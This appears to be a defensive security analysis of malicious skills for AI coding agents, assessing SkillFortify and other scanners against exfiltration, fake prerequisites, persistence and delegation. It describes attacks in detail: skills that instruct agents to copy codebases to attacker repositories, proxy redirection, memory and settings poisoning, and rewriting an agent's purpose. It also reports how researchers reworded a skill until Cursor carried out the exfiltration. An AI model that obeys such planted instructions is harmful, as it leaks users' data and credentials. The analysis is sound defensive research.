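For these experiments, Bhardwaj wrote a program that generated 540 skills, half malicious and half benign. Each malicious skill contained one of thirteen types of attack. A third of the skills were configuration files for Model Context Protocol servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. A skill counted as flagged if SkillFortify reported at least one finding of medium severity or higher.

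It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills, or 92.6%, and none of the 270 benign ones. It caught all 18 skills that escalated privileges and 28 of the 30 that sent data out in web requests. It missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a skill under the same name as an organisation's private skill so that the installer fetches the wrong one. It also missed four of the eight skills whose names imitated popular ones. Analysing a skill's own files could not reliably catch these twelve, which make up most of the 20 misses, because the deception depends on the names of other skills.

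All 250 detections came from SkillFortify's catalogue of dangerous text patterns, and a separate information-flow rule added none. One of Bhardwaj's sample skills is presented as a tool for managing environment variables, but it sends all of them to an outside server, labelled as telemetry. It declares only permission to read the environment, so the capability rules should also find a network violation, but the paper attributes the skill's detection to the pattern and information-flow rules instead.

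The detection rate is therefore not evidence for the confinement theorem. Testing the theorem would require running skills under monitoring and checking whether any access exceeded the inferred profile, which none of Bhardwaj's seven experiments does. The rate may also overstate how well the pattern catalogue detects attacks, because Bhardwaj drew the catalogue and the benchmark's attacks from largely the same studies of malicious skills and tools.

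The absence of false alarms is more likely due to the benign skills than to the analyser's soundness. Bhardwaj's program generated these skills to use only what they declared, with no unnecessary network access or running of other programs. Soundness limits only what an analyser misses. If anything, a sound analyser should raise more false alarms, since it overestimates what programs do. Bhardwaj says this twice, although another passage wrongly credits the theorem with guaranteeing that every finding is a genuine violation. Even at face value, zero out of 270 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 1.4%, according to Bhardwaj's 95% confidence interval.

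In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared twelve configurations of existing scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The benign skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and had passed its security screening. Most of the malicious skills were synthetic. The team ran each synthetic skill in a sandbox and kept it only if system records or a language model acting as judge confirmed the intended behaviour. Two of the scanners, one from Cisco and one from the software company Sentry, can run with fixed rules alone or with a language model as well.

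| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 548 |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| SkillScan-Security, rules only | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

Adding a language model to the Sentry and Cisco scanners greatly increased the share of malicious skills they caught, but it also increased false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that ordinary skills install helper programs, run shell commands and request access tokens, just as malicious ones do. Whether such an action is suspicious depends on the skill's stated purpose, so a fixed rule cannot judge it, and a language model does so unreliably. SkillScan-Security shows that rules alone can also catch most attacks, but it flags more than half of popular skills.

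Attention Tracker, which was designed to defend against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and not to detect malicious skills, had the most extreme result. It flagged every skill, malicious or benign, so its output could not be used to tell them apart.

Scores also depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Using only rules, Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% of attacks carried in code but only 18.7% of those carried in instructions to the model. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of the real malicious skills in the collection, most of which delivered malware in the same way. Guo and colleagues did not test SkillFortify, and its score of 92.6% is not comparable with the figures in the table because its benchmark used different attacks and artificial benign skills.

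*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely which attacks static analysis misses. Its tool scores each skill from 0 to 100 based on five kinds of evidence: dangerous keywords, unusual statistical features, data flowing from sensitive sources to outside destinations, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between the skill's declared capabilities and its code. The team tested it on 2,000 real skills, which they treated as benign, and 266 malicious ones they made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. At the chosen threshold, the tool caught 62.4% of the malicious skills, and the reported precision implies about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 real ones.

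The tool caught 26 of 28 skills that sent data out, because reading a credential, encoding it and sending it to a server leaves a recognisable sequence in the code. It caught only 5 of 12 prompt injection attacks, all of which contained blocks of code. It caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files or damaged their permissions, though with so few examples the true detection rate for such skills could be as high as about a quarter. Chen and colleagues describe these attacks as using "semantically normal code for abnormal purposes". The tool missed them because they used the same standard functions as legitimate clean-up scripts, so none of the five kinds of evidence showed anything unusual.

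A confinement check could do better on some of these destructive skills because it doesn't depend on inferring the author's purpose. Deleting a folder requires WRITE access to the filesystem, so if a skill declares only READ, the deletion is a violation whatever the reason for it, provided the analyser detects the operation. But a skill that is described as a disk cleaner and declares WRITE will pass the check whether it deletes temporary files or the user's work.

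The check also depends on skills accurately declaring what they do. Chen and colleagues found that declarations were inconsistent even among benign skills, so they gave the comparison between declared capabilities and code the lowest weight of their five kinds of evidence.

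## Data exfiltration

To exfiltrate data, a skill needs a source of private data, a path out, and a destination the attacker can read. A capability profile covers the source and the path only by resource type and doesn't cover the destination. Limits on capabilities can therefore stop some kinds of exfiltration but have no effect on others.

### Sources of private data

Files that hold passwords and keys are an obvious target. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 marketplace skills, reviewed 359 that their detector flagged, and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 posed as ordinary tools, and 35 of the 82 were built mainly to steal credentials or other secrets. One offered to prepare a software project for deployment, but it collected every project file likely to contain a key or password and uploaded them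 to what it called "team shared storage". A skill needs READ access to the filesystem to collect such files.

Malicious skills can also take data from environment variables. Li and colleagues point out that reading these variables leaves no trace in file access logs, so it is harder to detect than opening a credentials file.

A skill can also receive private data without reading any resource. If a user asks an agent to analyse her shares, the agent may pass the names of those shares to the skill. None of SkillFortify's eight resource types covers what the user tells the agent, so a skill with no access to files, the environment or databases can still receive data worth stealing.

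### Four paths out

| Path | Access needed | What the capability rules infer |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | network READ or WRITE | READ from a web address, WRITE if the request method submits data |
| Name lookup | network READ | no rule specific to lookups |
| Log or shared file | filesystem WRITE | filesystem WRITE |
| Service or proxy that the skill tells the agent to use | network READ or WRITE | the same as for a web request |

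The most direct of the four paths is a web request, in which a script sends the data to the attacker's server.

Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name to find its numerical address. If no nearby server has stored the answer, the query goes to a server that answers for the name's owner. Data embedded in the name reach that owner even if the computer never connects to the site. Under Bhardwaj's definitions, a lookup seems to belong at the READ level, because it observes the network without changing it. But the capability rules match web addresses and request methods, so a lookup alone may not register as network access. SkillFortify still flagged 17 of the 18 benchmark skills that sent data out this way, using its catalogue of dangerous patterns, which carries no guarantee.

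Writing to a log or shared file requires no network access, because something else can carry the data away later, such as a backup service, another skill, or a person who shares the log when asking for help. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that answers questions about the user's Chrome browsing history. It copies the entire history to a temporary location that any program on the machine can read, and never deletes the copy. The paper treats this as carelessness rather than an attack. The skill doesn't send the data anywhere, but an attacker with another program on the same machine could collect the file. The skill's profile would contain only READ and WRITE access to the filesystem, which is normal for a skill that keeps temporary files.

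In the fourth path, the skill's instructions specify a server through which the agent sends its requests. Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that routed every request for market data through a proxy, a server that passes messages between a program and the sites it uses. The skill's text supplied the address and login details for the proxy, which the attacker controlled. Share symbols, portfolio identifiers and any session tokens (which let their holder act as a logged-in user) passed through it. The skill ran no shell commands and read no local files. Etteib and colleagues rank this among the hardest patterns to detect by analysing code alone, because the whole attack is one line of configuration.

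They add that the attacker could observe all the queries and alter the replies. That is true of unencrypted requests, but if the agent has an encrypted connection to the data provider, a proxy of this kind can normally see which sites the agent contacts and when, but not what it sends them. In either case, SkillFortify's rules would infer network access from the addresses in the skill, and a legitimate stock-analysis skill would need that access too.

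Attackers can redirect the agent's own traffic in a similar way. Li and colleagues describe a vulnerability in Claude Code that let a project's settings send all the agent's communication with its model, including authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. In *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026), the security company Mitiga describes finding attackers' settings of this kind. Its investigation covered more than 50,000 instruction files in over 7,000 public repositories, according to the company's statement on Business Wire. A skill needs only WRITE access to the filesystem to change such a setting. The agent then sends the data over a connection it would have opened anyway, which the skill's profile doesn't cover.

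### When limits on access are enough

Confinement prevents exfiltration if the declaration omits either every source of private data or every way to send data out. The skill must also stay within its declaration, which requires either an analyser that has extracted all the relevant operations or a sandbox that blocks undeclared ones.

Suppose the invoice skill includes its own table of exchange rates and declares only READ access to the filesystem. It can read the invoices, but it cannot contact a server or save a copy in a shared folder. If its author adds a web request, the analyser infers network access from the address and reports a violation. The agent might still repeat private data in its replies, which the skill's profile does not cover.

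A currency converter that declares only READ access to the network cannot open the user's invoices or read her passwords. It can still disclose whatever the agent gives it, such as the amount she wants to convert. This risk may be acceptable, and it is much smaller than the risk from a skill that can search her files.

Both examples depend on the skill having no shell access. Shell commands can read files and open network connections, so a skill that declares only WRITE access to the shell may be able to both read data and send it out.

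Mitiga's *007*, published in February 2026, describes a demonstration with a skill for writing software tests. The researchers installed the skill in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Most of the skill was sound advice on testing, but its last step was an instruction to copy the entire project to a public repository that the attacker controlled.

Cursor did not fully follow the instructions on the first run. The researchers asked it to help make the skill quieter and less dependent on user input, and it wrote a list of commands to allow. They also added a "definition of done", a list of conditions the agent must check before it treats a task as finished, and included the transfer in that list. The agent then wrote good tests, sent out the codebase and gave the user a summary of its work.

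The user had to respond four times during the task. Mitiga later stated that the transfer happened "without user prompts", which seems inconsistent with the original account unless none of the four responses concerned the transfer. The file skill-audit.log was empty after two runs, but Mitiga doesn't explain what it normally records, so the empty file doesn't show that the transfer left no trace elsewhere on the machine. The transfer did leave a visible branch and pull request in the attacker's repository, where the victim would have no reason to look. Li and colleagues note that the agent used the same network channels it uses for legitimate work, so distinguishing the transfer from ordinary activity would require monitoring built for that purpose.

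A violation check would have helped only if the author had left something out of the declaration. Writing and running tests requires WRITE access to the filesystem and the shell. If the author had declared these but not the network, the repository's web address would have produced a violation, but the skill could have passed if network access had been declared too. A careful user might ask why a testing skill needs the network, but test tools often use it innocently to download software packages.

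### The same access with different effects

The original invoice skill failed the check because it read an API key from the environment and submitted data to the exchange-rate service. In a hypothetical variant, the service needs no key and accepts an ordinary web request with the currency in the URL. The author declares READ access to the filesystem and the network.

A malicious script reads each invoice and requests the exchange rate for its currency, as a legitimate script would, but also puts the customer's name and bank details in the URL it requests. Whoever runs the server can record the URL and so obtain the details.

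| | Honest script | Malicious script |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred filesystem access | READ | READ |
| Inferred network access | READ | READ |
| Violations | none | none |
| What the server receives | a currency | a currency and the customer's details |

The two scripts have the same inferred profile and the same declaration, so the violation check must give them the same result. Even a profile that listed the exact folder and website would not distinguish them, because both scripts read the same invoices and contact the same site.

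The levels of access fit files better than networks. Reading a file doesn't normally send anything to the person who wrote it, but reading a web page requires sending a request to the server. READ access to the network is therefore enough to send data out, and withholding WRITE access offers little protection against exfiltration. Bhardwaj could require WRITE access for every web request, but the honest script would then need it too, and the two profiles would still be identical.

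The scripts differ in information flow. The malicious script puts the customer's details from the invoice into the request. An analyser could detect this only by working out how the request depends on what the script has read, and the inferred profile doesn't include that dependence.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to an untrusted program, which Lampson called a service. System designers already knew how to stop a service from accessing data the customer had not granted it, but the service could still leak the data it needed for its work. Lampson observed that a customer can notice incorrect results but generally sees no sign of a leak.

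Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem. In his sense, a confined program cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller, which is a stricter requirement than the property in Bhardwaj's theorems. The malicious invoice script stays within its declared capabilities, so it is confined in Bhardwaj's sense but not in Lampson's.

Lampson listed several ways for a service to leak data. It could store the data until its owner next called it, write them to a file its owner could read, or send a message to one of its owner's programs. It could also encode them in the customer's bill, since the owner has to receive a copy.

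In one of his examples, a service leaks data using only permission to read files. Some operating systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The service can hold a file open or close it, and the service's owner can test whether the file is available. Each test reveals one bit. With two more files to coordinate the timing, the service can send a message of any length.

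In another example, the service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program measures the effect on the machine's performance. This signal is slow and noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can transmit the message reliably as long as the service affects performance at all.

He sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels include files and anything else that one program can change and another can examine, such as whether a file is locked. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information but can carry more. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are "not intended for information transfer at all". For the invoice skill, a log in a shared folder would be a storage channel, a request for an exchange rate would be a legitimate channel, and the timing of those requests could serve as a covert channel.

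Capability profiles don't cover processor time or the timing of actions, so a skill with access to none of the eight resources could still use Lampson's last method. This is probably a minor danger for most users, because the attacker would need another program on the machine to measure the signal. Neither Mitiga's demonstration nor the stock-analysis skill needed a covert channel, since the agent's ordinary network access was enough.

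The simplest way to prevent all these leaks is to forbid a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson rejected this as impractical and proposed that a confined program could call trusted programs, but any untrusted program it called must also be confined. Under this rule, a skill could start an installed backup program only if that program were trusted or confined.

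### Noninterference

Lampson described leaks mainly through examples. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) precisely defined their absence, which it called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. The definition also works for a set of commands, and that version is more convenient for skills.

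Let *w* be any sequence of commands that people might give to a system, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the system has carried them out. Let *w* ∖ *A* be the same sequence with every command in the set *A* deleted. The commands in *A* do not interfere with *u* if

view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* ∖ *A*) for every sequence *w*.

In other words, *u* can never tell whether anyone used those commands. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If the file doesn't exist at the start and these commands do not interfere with *u*, the system will always report to *u* that there is no such file, whatever other people have done with it.

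For the invoice skill, let *A* contain the commands that save or edit invoices, and let *u* be the operator of the exchange-rate site. The malicious script fails the test because the operator sees a customer's bank details, which they would not have seen if nobody had saved the invoice.

The honest script also fails. It requests the euro rate only if there is an invoice in euros, so the operator learns something about the invoices from each request. The script could pass if it downloaded the full table of rates on every run, whether or not there were any invoices. If the operator can see when requests arrive, their timing also must not depend on the invoices.

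Strict noninterference would rule out many useful skills, but Goguen and Meseguer let each organisation choose its own security policy, a set of noninterference requirements. A policy can allow one group to affect another only through particular commands. For the invoice skill, it might allow invoices to affect the exchange-rate site only through a command that requests the rate for a currency on a fixed list.

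This would stop the script from sending bank details directly, but it could still encode them in its choice of currencies. If the list has 32 currencies, each request can carry at most 5 bits this way, because 2⁵ = 32. A 128-bit encryption key would take at least 26 requests to send, whereas a script that could write any address would need only one.

Lampson had similarly suggested that a confined program's caller should determine everything the program puts into a legitimate or covert channel, and that the operating system should enforce this. The system might slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity to disguise its behaviour. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate, as the list of currencies does. According to Purdue University lecture notes, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with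 little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the systems down unreasonably.

Noninterference defines what an analysis should establish, but it is difficult to establish for a real program. Goguen and Meseguer criticised information-flow techniques for joining possible flows into chains, many of which cannot occur. For example, a script might save invoice totals in a settings file and later read a web address from the same file. An analyser that treats the file as a single item will report a flow from the invoices to the web request, even though the totals and the address are separate entries. Treating the file this way makes the analysis less likely to miss a real flow but produces false alarms.

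### SkillFortify's information-flow rule

SkillFortify has an information-flow rule that works separately from its capability analysis. Bhardwaj describes it as following data from sensitive sources, such as environment variables, to untrusted destinations. But according to his account of the experiment, the rule checks only whether a skill contains both an operation that encodes data and an untrusted network destination.

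A skill that encodes data and contacts an unfamiliar site may not be sending the encoded data there. For example, it might encode an image for a web page and separately fetch a weather forecast from the site. The rule as described also gives no reason to flag the malicious invoice script if it sends the bank details as plain text.

Bhardwaj tested whether the information-flow rule caught anything that SkillFortify's pattern catalogue missed. For each of the 270 malicious skills in his benchmark, he removed the rule's findings and checked whether SkillFortify would still have flagged the skill. The rule had fired 44 times, always on skills that the patterns had also flagged, so SkillFortify detected the same 250 skills with or without it. The target for this experiment was any improvement from the rule, and it was the only one of the paper's seven experiments to miss its target.

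Bhardwaj leaves open whether the method or the benchmark is responsible. He had expected the rule to catch attacks spread across several operations so that no single pattern would match them. The benchmark contained no such attacks, because every skill with both an encoding operation and an untrusted destination also contained text that matched a pattern. A fair test would need attacks whose individual operations match no pattern, and Bhardwaj did not build such a test.

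His figures support the view that the benchmark left little room for improvement. Of the 20 malicious skills that SkillFortify missed, 12 relied on deceptive names and 3 on prompt injection. The rule might reasonably have caught the other five: two that sent data in web requests, one that used name lookups, one that stole credentials and one with an encoded payload. Catching all five would have raised the detection rate by less than two percentage points. But the rule caught none of them, so the experiment provides no evidence that it works.

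The paper's introduction nonetheless claims that combining the two methods reveals attacks "invisible to pure pattern matching alone", which the experiment contradicts. Bhardwaj also argues that the rule adds confidence, because a skill flagged by both methods is suspect for two independent reasons. These reasons are not obviously independent, since both methods examine the same text and the rule never fired without a pattern match.

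### Which flows are acceptable

Even an exact information-flow analysis would show only that certain data reach a certain server. A translation skill has to send the user's text to a translation service, and an email skill has to send messages to other people. To decide whether a flow is exfiltration, one must also know who should receive the data and for what purpose.

Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues tried to automate this judgment. Their tool, SkillPrivus, uses a language model to analyse a skill's code and prose without running the skill. It lists each operation on personal data, with the lines that support the finding. For code, it traces backwards to the statements that determine which data the operation handles. It then compares each operation with the skill's stated purpose and with the usual expectations for that kind of data, such as health records.

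SkillPrivus flagged at least one operation in 307 (54.5%) of the 563 skills that handled personal data. The most common problem, found in 54.2% of flagged operations, was handling kinds of data outside the skill's purpose. In another 33.7%, the data went to an inappropriate recipient or shared location. One skill for talking to Apple Health data sent users' health questions and an API key to an outside company not named in its description. SkillPrivus also flagged 24 of 37 skills from NVIDIA's official collection, which NVIDIA scans for vulnerabilities and malicious intent before publication.

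These are potential problems rather than confirmed leaks, and most probably involve no attacker. To test SkillPrivus's judgments, three annotators labelled 311 operations from 21 skills. The tool agreed with them 83.2% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another. But most of the operations were appropriate, so raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.35 between the tool and the annotators and 0.48 among the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 54.5% is therefore better read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

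Comparison with a stated purpose has the same weakness as comparison with declared capabilities, because the skill's author writes both. A broad enough description could justify almost any data flow. To limit this, SkillPrivus requires credentials, health information and other especially sensitive data to stay on the user's machine unless the skill's files explicitly require the user's consent. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement does not show that the skill obtains consent when it runs.

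## Privilege escalation

Some stolen data, such as access tokens, also give the thief new privileges. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes TrojanPony, a campaign of fake coding skills in which the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to put malware into 20 real developers' repositories. This is a form of privilege escalation, but researchers use that term for several things, and confinement by definition prevents only one of them.

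### Three boundaries

A skill can exceed its declared capabilities. It can exceed the privileges of the user's session, for instance by gaining administrator rights that the user lacks. It can also keep or widen its authority after the task ends, for instance by scheduling a program to run every night.

Bhardwaj defines privilege escalation as a skill exceeding its declaration. Guo and colleagues use the term for crossing the session boundary, for example by abusing administrator commands or escaping from a container (an isolated environment for running programs). They classify surviving past the end of the task separately, as persistence.

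Suppose the invoice skill declares READ access to the filesystem and the network. If it runs a shell command, it exceeds its declaration, even if the user could have run the same command herself. Confinement means that a skill cannot exceed its declaration. With only READ access, the invoice skill can't schedule a program or run an administrator command either, so confinement also protects the other two boundaries.

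That protection disappears if the author declares WRITE access to the shell. A capability profile records the type of resource but not the account that uses it, so a command has the same level whether it runs as an ordinary user or as an administrator. None of the inference rules assigns Bhardwaj's ADMIN level, which might seem to mark this difference. The operating system enforces the session boundary instead, and to cross it a skill must exploit a flaw in that protection or persuade someone to approve the extra access.

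Profiles also don't cover timing. A skill can use access it has declared to schedule a program to run later. The scheduler then starts the program, and nobody compares the program's actions with the skill's declaration.

Real attackers seem to have little need for privileges beyond those of the session, probably because a developer's session already gives them access to most of what they want. Guo and colleagues classed only 15 (2.1%) of the 703 real malicious skills they collected from ClawHub as privilege escalation. This may be an undercount, because each skill received only one behaviour label. A skill that installed malware which later tried to gain administrator rights could have been labelled as malware delivery instead.

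Writing a skill that escalates privileges is not especially difficult. The team generated 310 candidates meant to exceed the session's privileges, and 277 passed its sandbox test. The least reliable design split the attack between SKILL.md and a script, both of which had to fit the machine's file paths and permissions. Of the 97 candidates with this design, 72 passed. But a candidate could pass if system records showed it running an expected command, so some of the 277 may have tried and failed to gain privileges.

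### Fake prerequisites

Most of the malicious skills in these collections relied on a fake prerequisite. The SKILL.md file describes a useful function, such as summarizing YouTube videos, but contains instructions for the user or agent to install a helper program first. The helper is malware that runs with the user's access and can remain on the machine after the user deletes the skill.

The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from the ClawHavoc campaign (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). On Windows, the campaign's supposed helper could record keystrokes. On a Mac, the skill sent the user to a text-sharing site for an installation command, which fetched Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser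 data, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Attackers rarely put the whole attack in the skill, as the six skills outside the campaign show. Three used a fake login tool as the prerequisite. Two consisted mostly of working code, but one hidden line in each fetched commands from the attacker's server and gave the attacker an interactive shell. Only one of the 341 skills, a weather skill that sent the agent's credentials file to an outside site, seems to have contained all of its harmful code.

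By 16 February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, some posing as security scanners. The marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

Guo and colleagues found fake prerequisites in 607 of the 703 skills in their sample, or 86.3%. They collected publicly reported skills and others from the same accounts, a method that favours large campaigns. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703. The percentage therefore reflects the habits of a few prolific attackers and is a poor guide to what a new attacker would do.

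After the first campaign, Pogorelec (2026) reported more malicious skills that November in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, though some of them may also appear in earlier counts.

The access that static analysis detects depends on how the skill's author presents the prerequisite. SkillFortify infers READ access to the network from a link and WRITE access to the shell from a command. In ClawHavoc's Mac version, the installation command was on another site, so the tool might extract only a link. A skill that summarises online videos needs the network anyway, so its author could declare READ access and pass the violation check.

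If the user follows the link and runs the command herself, the skill has only displayed instructions. It remains confined in Bhardwaj's sense, and even a perfect sandbox around it would have nothing to block. If the agent runs the command, a sandbox could block it, provided the skill has not declared shell access.

Better analysis of the skill's files would not solve this. Let *F* be those files and let *p* be the program at the link. The analyser never examines *p*, so the profile it infers, *I*(*F*), is the same whatever *p* does. To be sound for everything that follows from installing the skill, it would need

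access(*p*) ⊑ *I*(*F*) for every program *p* that the attacker might put there.

The attacker can put any program there, so *I*(*F*) would have to cover everything a program could do in the user's session. The same files could lead to a harmless PDF converter during a review and a password stealer the next day.

An analyser could extend Metere's rule for unexamined programs to any skill that requires an outside program, but it would then reject nearly all the honest ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that skills can evade static analysis by fetching harmful code later. SkillFortify's pattern catalogue flags some suspicious downloads but offers no guarantee.

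The outside program may be only an intermediate step. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes skills whose malicious behaviour appeared two or more stages after an apparently harmless start. Some posed as debugging helpers and downloaded scripts, which led to cryptocurrency miners being installed and SSH keys being stolen.

TrojanPony's malware came inside the skill, whereas a skill that relies on a fake prerequisite may contain nothing harmful for a scanner to detect. ThreatRoundup reports that each fake skill included a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious library from the same folder. One version ran the updater with elevated privileges, apparently crossing the session boundary too. An analyser able to examine compiled programs could in principle have found the library, but in late November 2026 a public directory still listed one of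 these skills with three passing security audits.

After the first reports of ClawHavoc, ClawHub added automated screening. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five unblocked malicious skills in its analysis of February to May 2026. Three delivered programs that steal passwords and other private data. Two of these three, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the financial charting service TradingView and used almost the same prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's screening had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

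The third, omnicogg, delivered Atomic macOS Stealer from a server already well known from ClawHavoc. Another security company had publicly identified the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to establish how common such skills were, but these three show that a well-known attack could still get through.

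### The agent's own files

An agent keeps files that shape its later sessions. They can include its settings, notes it has saved as memory and a description of its identity and purpose. A skill that changes these files can influence the agent long after the original task.

Guo and colleagues describe a skill called project-init, whose setup script added an entry to Claude Code's settings. The entry made Claude Code download and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

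A skill could also make a temporary permission permanent by adding a rule to the settings file. Permission from a skill's allowed-tools list ends with the user's next message, but a permission rule in the settings file lasts until someone removes it and also applies to work unrelated to the skill.

Two other skills in the sample tried to change the agent's purpose. A helper script replaced the sentence stating that purpose with one about serving the attacker's project, and added instructions to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to those agents. Guo and colleagues classify 12 of their 703 skills (1.7%) as targeting the agent's identity, goals or instructions rather than the machine it runs on.

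A malicious skill's effects can also persist through memory files. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports skills that changed what an agent would do the next time it started. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions planted in a memory file may survive indefinitely after the user removes the skill, and advises incident investigators to inspect these files by hand.

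All these changes persist after the task ends. In SkillFortify's profile, they appear at most as WRITE access to the filesystem, the same level that a skill needs to save a spreadsheet. Metere's more detailed analysis records which folder a script writes to, so it could distinguish the agent's settings from an output folder if the script names the location openly. But SKILL.md might only contain an instruction for the agent to remember something, in which case the skill may have no file operation for either tool to extract.

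The operating system's scheduler provides a similar route outside the agent. According to Unit 42, some early ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters also created scheduled jobs that kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. Deleting a skill's directory therefore may not undo the skill's changes, and a user may also need to check the agent's settings, its memory and the machine's scheduled jobs.

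### Accounts already logged in

People connect agents to their email, code repositories and trading accounts so that the agents can act for them without asking for a password each time. A skill that directs an agent can use those accounts too, which is another confused deputy problem. The online service receives a valid request from a logged-in user and has little reason to refuse it.

Such an action may cross none of the three boundaries. The user could have sent the same request herself, so the skill hasn't exceeded what her session allows. If the skill's author declared WRITE access to the network, it hasn't exceeded its declaration either. But the effect can outlast the task if the skill uses the account to create a new access token or forward future emails to someone else.

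Static analysis can show that a skill submits data to a website and may identify the site. But the capability profile records only WRITE access to the network, whether the skill posts a comment or transfers money. None of the eight resource types represents an online account or the actions its owner has authorised.

The other two skills that Unit 42 found were built to profit from what agents can do for their users. One, called letssendit, told agents to send cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet as part of the launch of a new token. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 doesn't report how much money the scheme made.

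The money-radar skill was presented as an adviser on banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time the agent used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from a website its publisher controlled, and its instructions were always to recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time. Because the skill fetched the list with a shell command, its author would have had to declare WRITE access to the shell as well as READ access to the network. With both declared, money-radar would have stayed within all three boundaries. The harm came from biased advice, which limits on access don't address.

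Unit 42 argues that installing a skill results in "complete control over the agent's identity". This is closer to the truth for an agent that trades or sends messages unattended, but it overstates a skill's control over agents that still ask the user before consequential actions.

### Delegation to another skill

A skill can also gain access by invoking another skill that has that access. Suppose the invoice skill has no shell access but can invoke other skills, and the user has installed a skill that deploys websites through the shell. The invoice skill could then invoke the deployment skill to run a command. SkillFortify would infer that the invoice skill has WRITE access to skill invocation but no shell access. Both skills could pass the violation check, although together they would let the invoice skill's author use the shell.

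Bhardwaj proposes a rule to prevent privilege escalation when one skill delegates to another. For each resource, the delegated skill can have at most the access level it declares or the level held by the skill that called it, whichever is lower.

| Resource | Invoice skill holds | Deployment skill declares | Deployment skill receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | READ | READ | READ |
| Network | READ | WRITE | READ |
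| Shell | NONE | WRITE | NONE |
| Skill invocation | WRITE | NONE | NONE |

The deployment skill would keep its shell access when the user invoked it directly, but not when the invoice skill invoked it.

The rule also applies to longer chains, in which each skill calls the next. Let *G*₁ be the access that the first skill holds, *G*₂ the access of the skill it calls, and so on. The rule requires

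*G*ₖ₊₁ ⊑ *G*ₖ for every *k*.

It follows by induction that no skill in the chain has more access than the first. This is clearly true of the first skill itself, since *G*₁ ⊑ *G*₁. Now suppose it is true of skill *k*, so that *G*ₖ ⊑ *G*₁. The rule gives *G*ₖ₊₁ ⊑ *G*ₖ, and together these give

*G*ₖ₊₁ ⊑ *G*ₖ ⊑ *G*₁.

So it is also true of skill *k* + 1, and therefore of every skill in the chain. Each call can keep or lower the level of access to a resource, but never raise it.

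The proof follows directly from the rule. The rule limits the chain's access only to what the first skill holds, so the bound is useless if that skill has ADMIN access to everything. The rule also doesn't cover changes that persist after a skill runs. A child skill with WRITE access to the filesystem could change the agent's settings and widen the access of later sessions without breaking the rule.

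The proof also requires *G* to include all the access a skill has. In Bhardwaj's design, a skill can hold capabilities from the moment its sandbox starts, or receive them through an introduction by a third skill. If the deployment skill kept shell access from either source while working for the invoice skill, the chain would no longer limit it.

Bhardwaj's formula for the rule uses declared capabilities. Each skill's author declares these separately, before anyone knows which skills will call each other. Taken literally, the formula can only forbid calls to a child that declares more capabilities than its parent. Limiting what the child receives, as in the table, fits Bhardwaj's verbal description better and lets the child run with reduced access.

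The rule would still block some useful arrangements. A skill with little access might legitimately need a more powerful skill to perform one narrow task, such as publishing a finished report. The parent would need all the access required for that task, even if it never used the access itself. An exception would have to specify what the parent may request, which a profile of eight levels cannot express.

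The software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls should enforce the rule. The operating system can't do this alone, because both skills normally run under the same user account. The language model can't be relied on either, because it reads both skills' instructions in one conversation and a malicious skill can try to mislead it. A static check could compare the two profiles in advance if one skill named the other in its files, but agents often choose a skill only when a request arrives.

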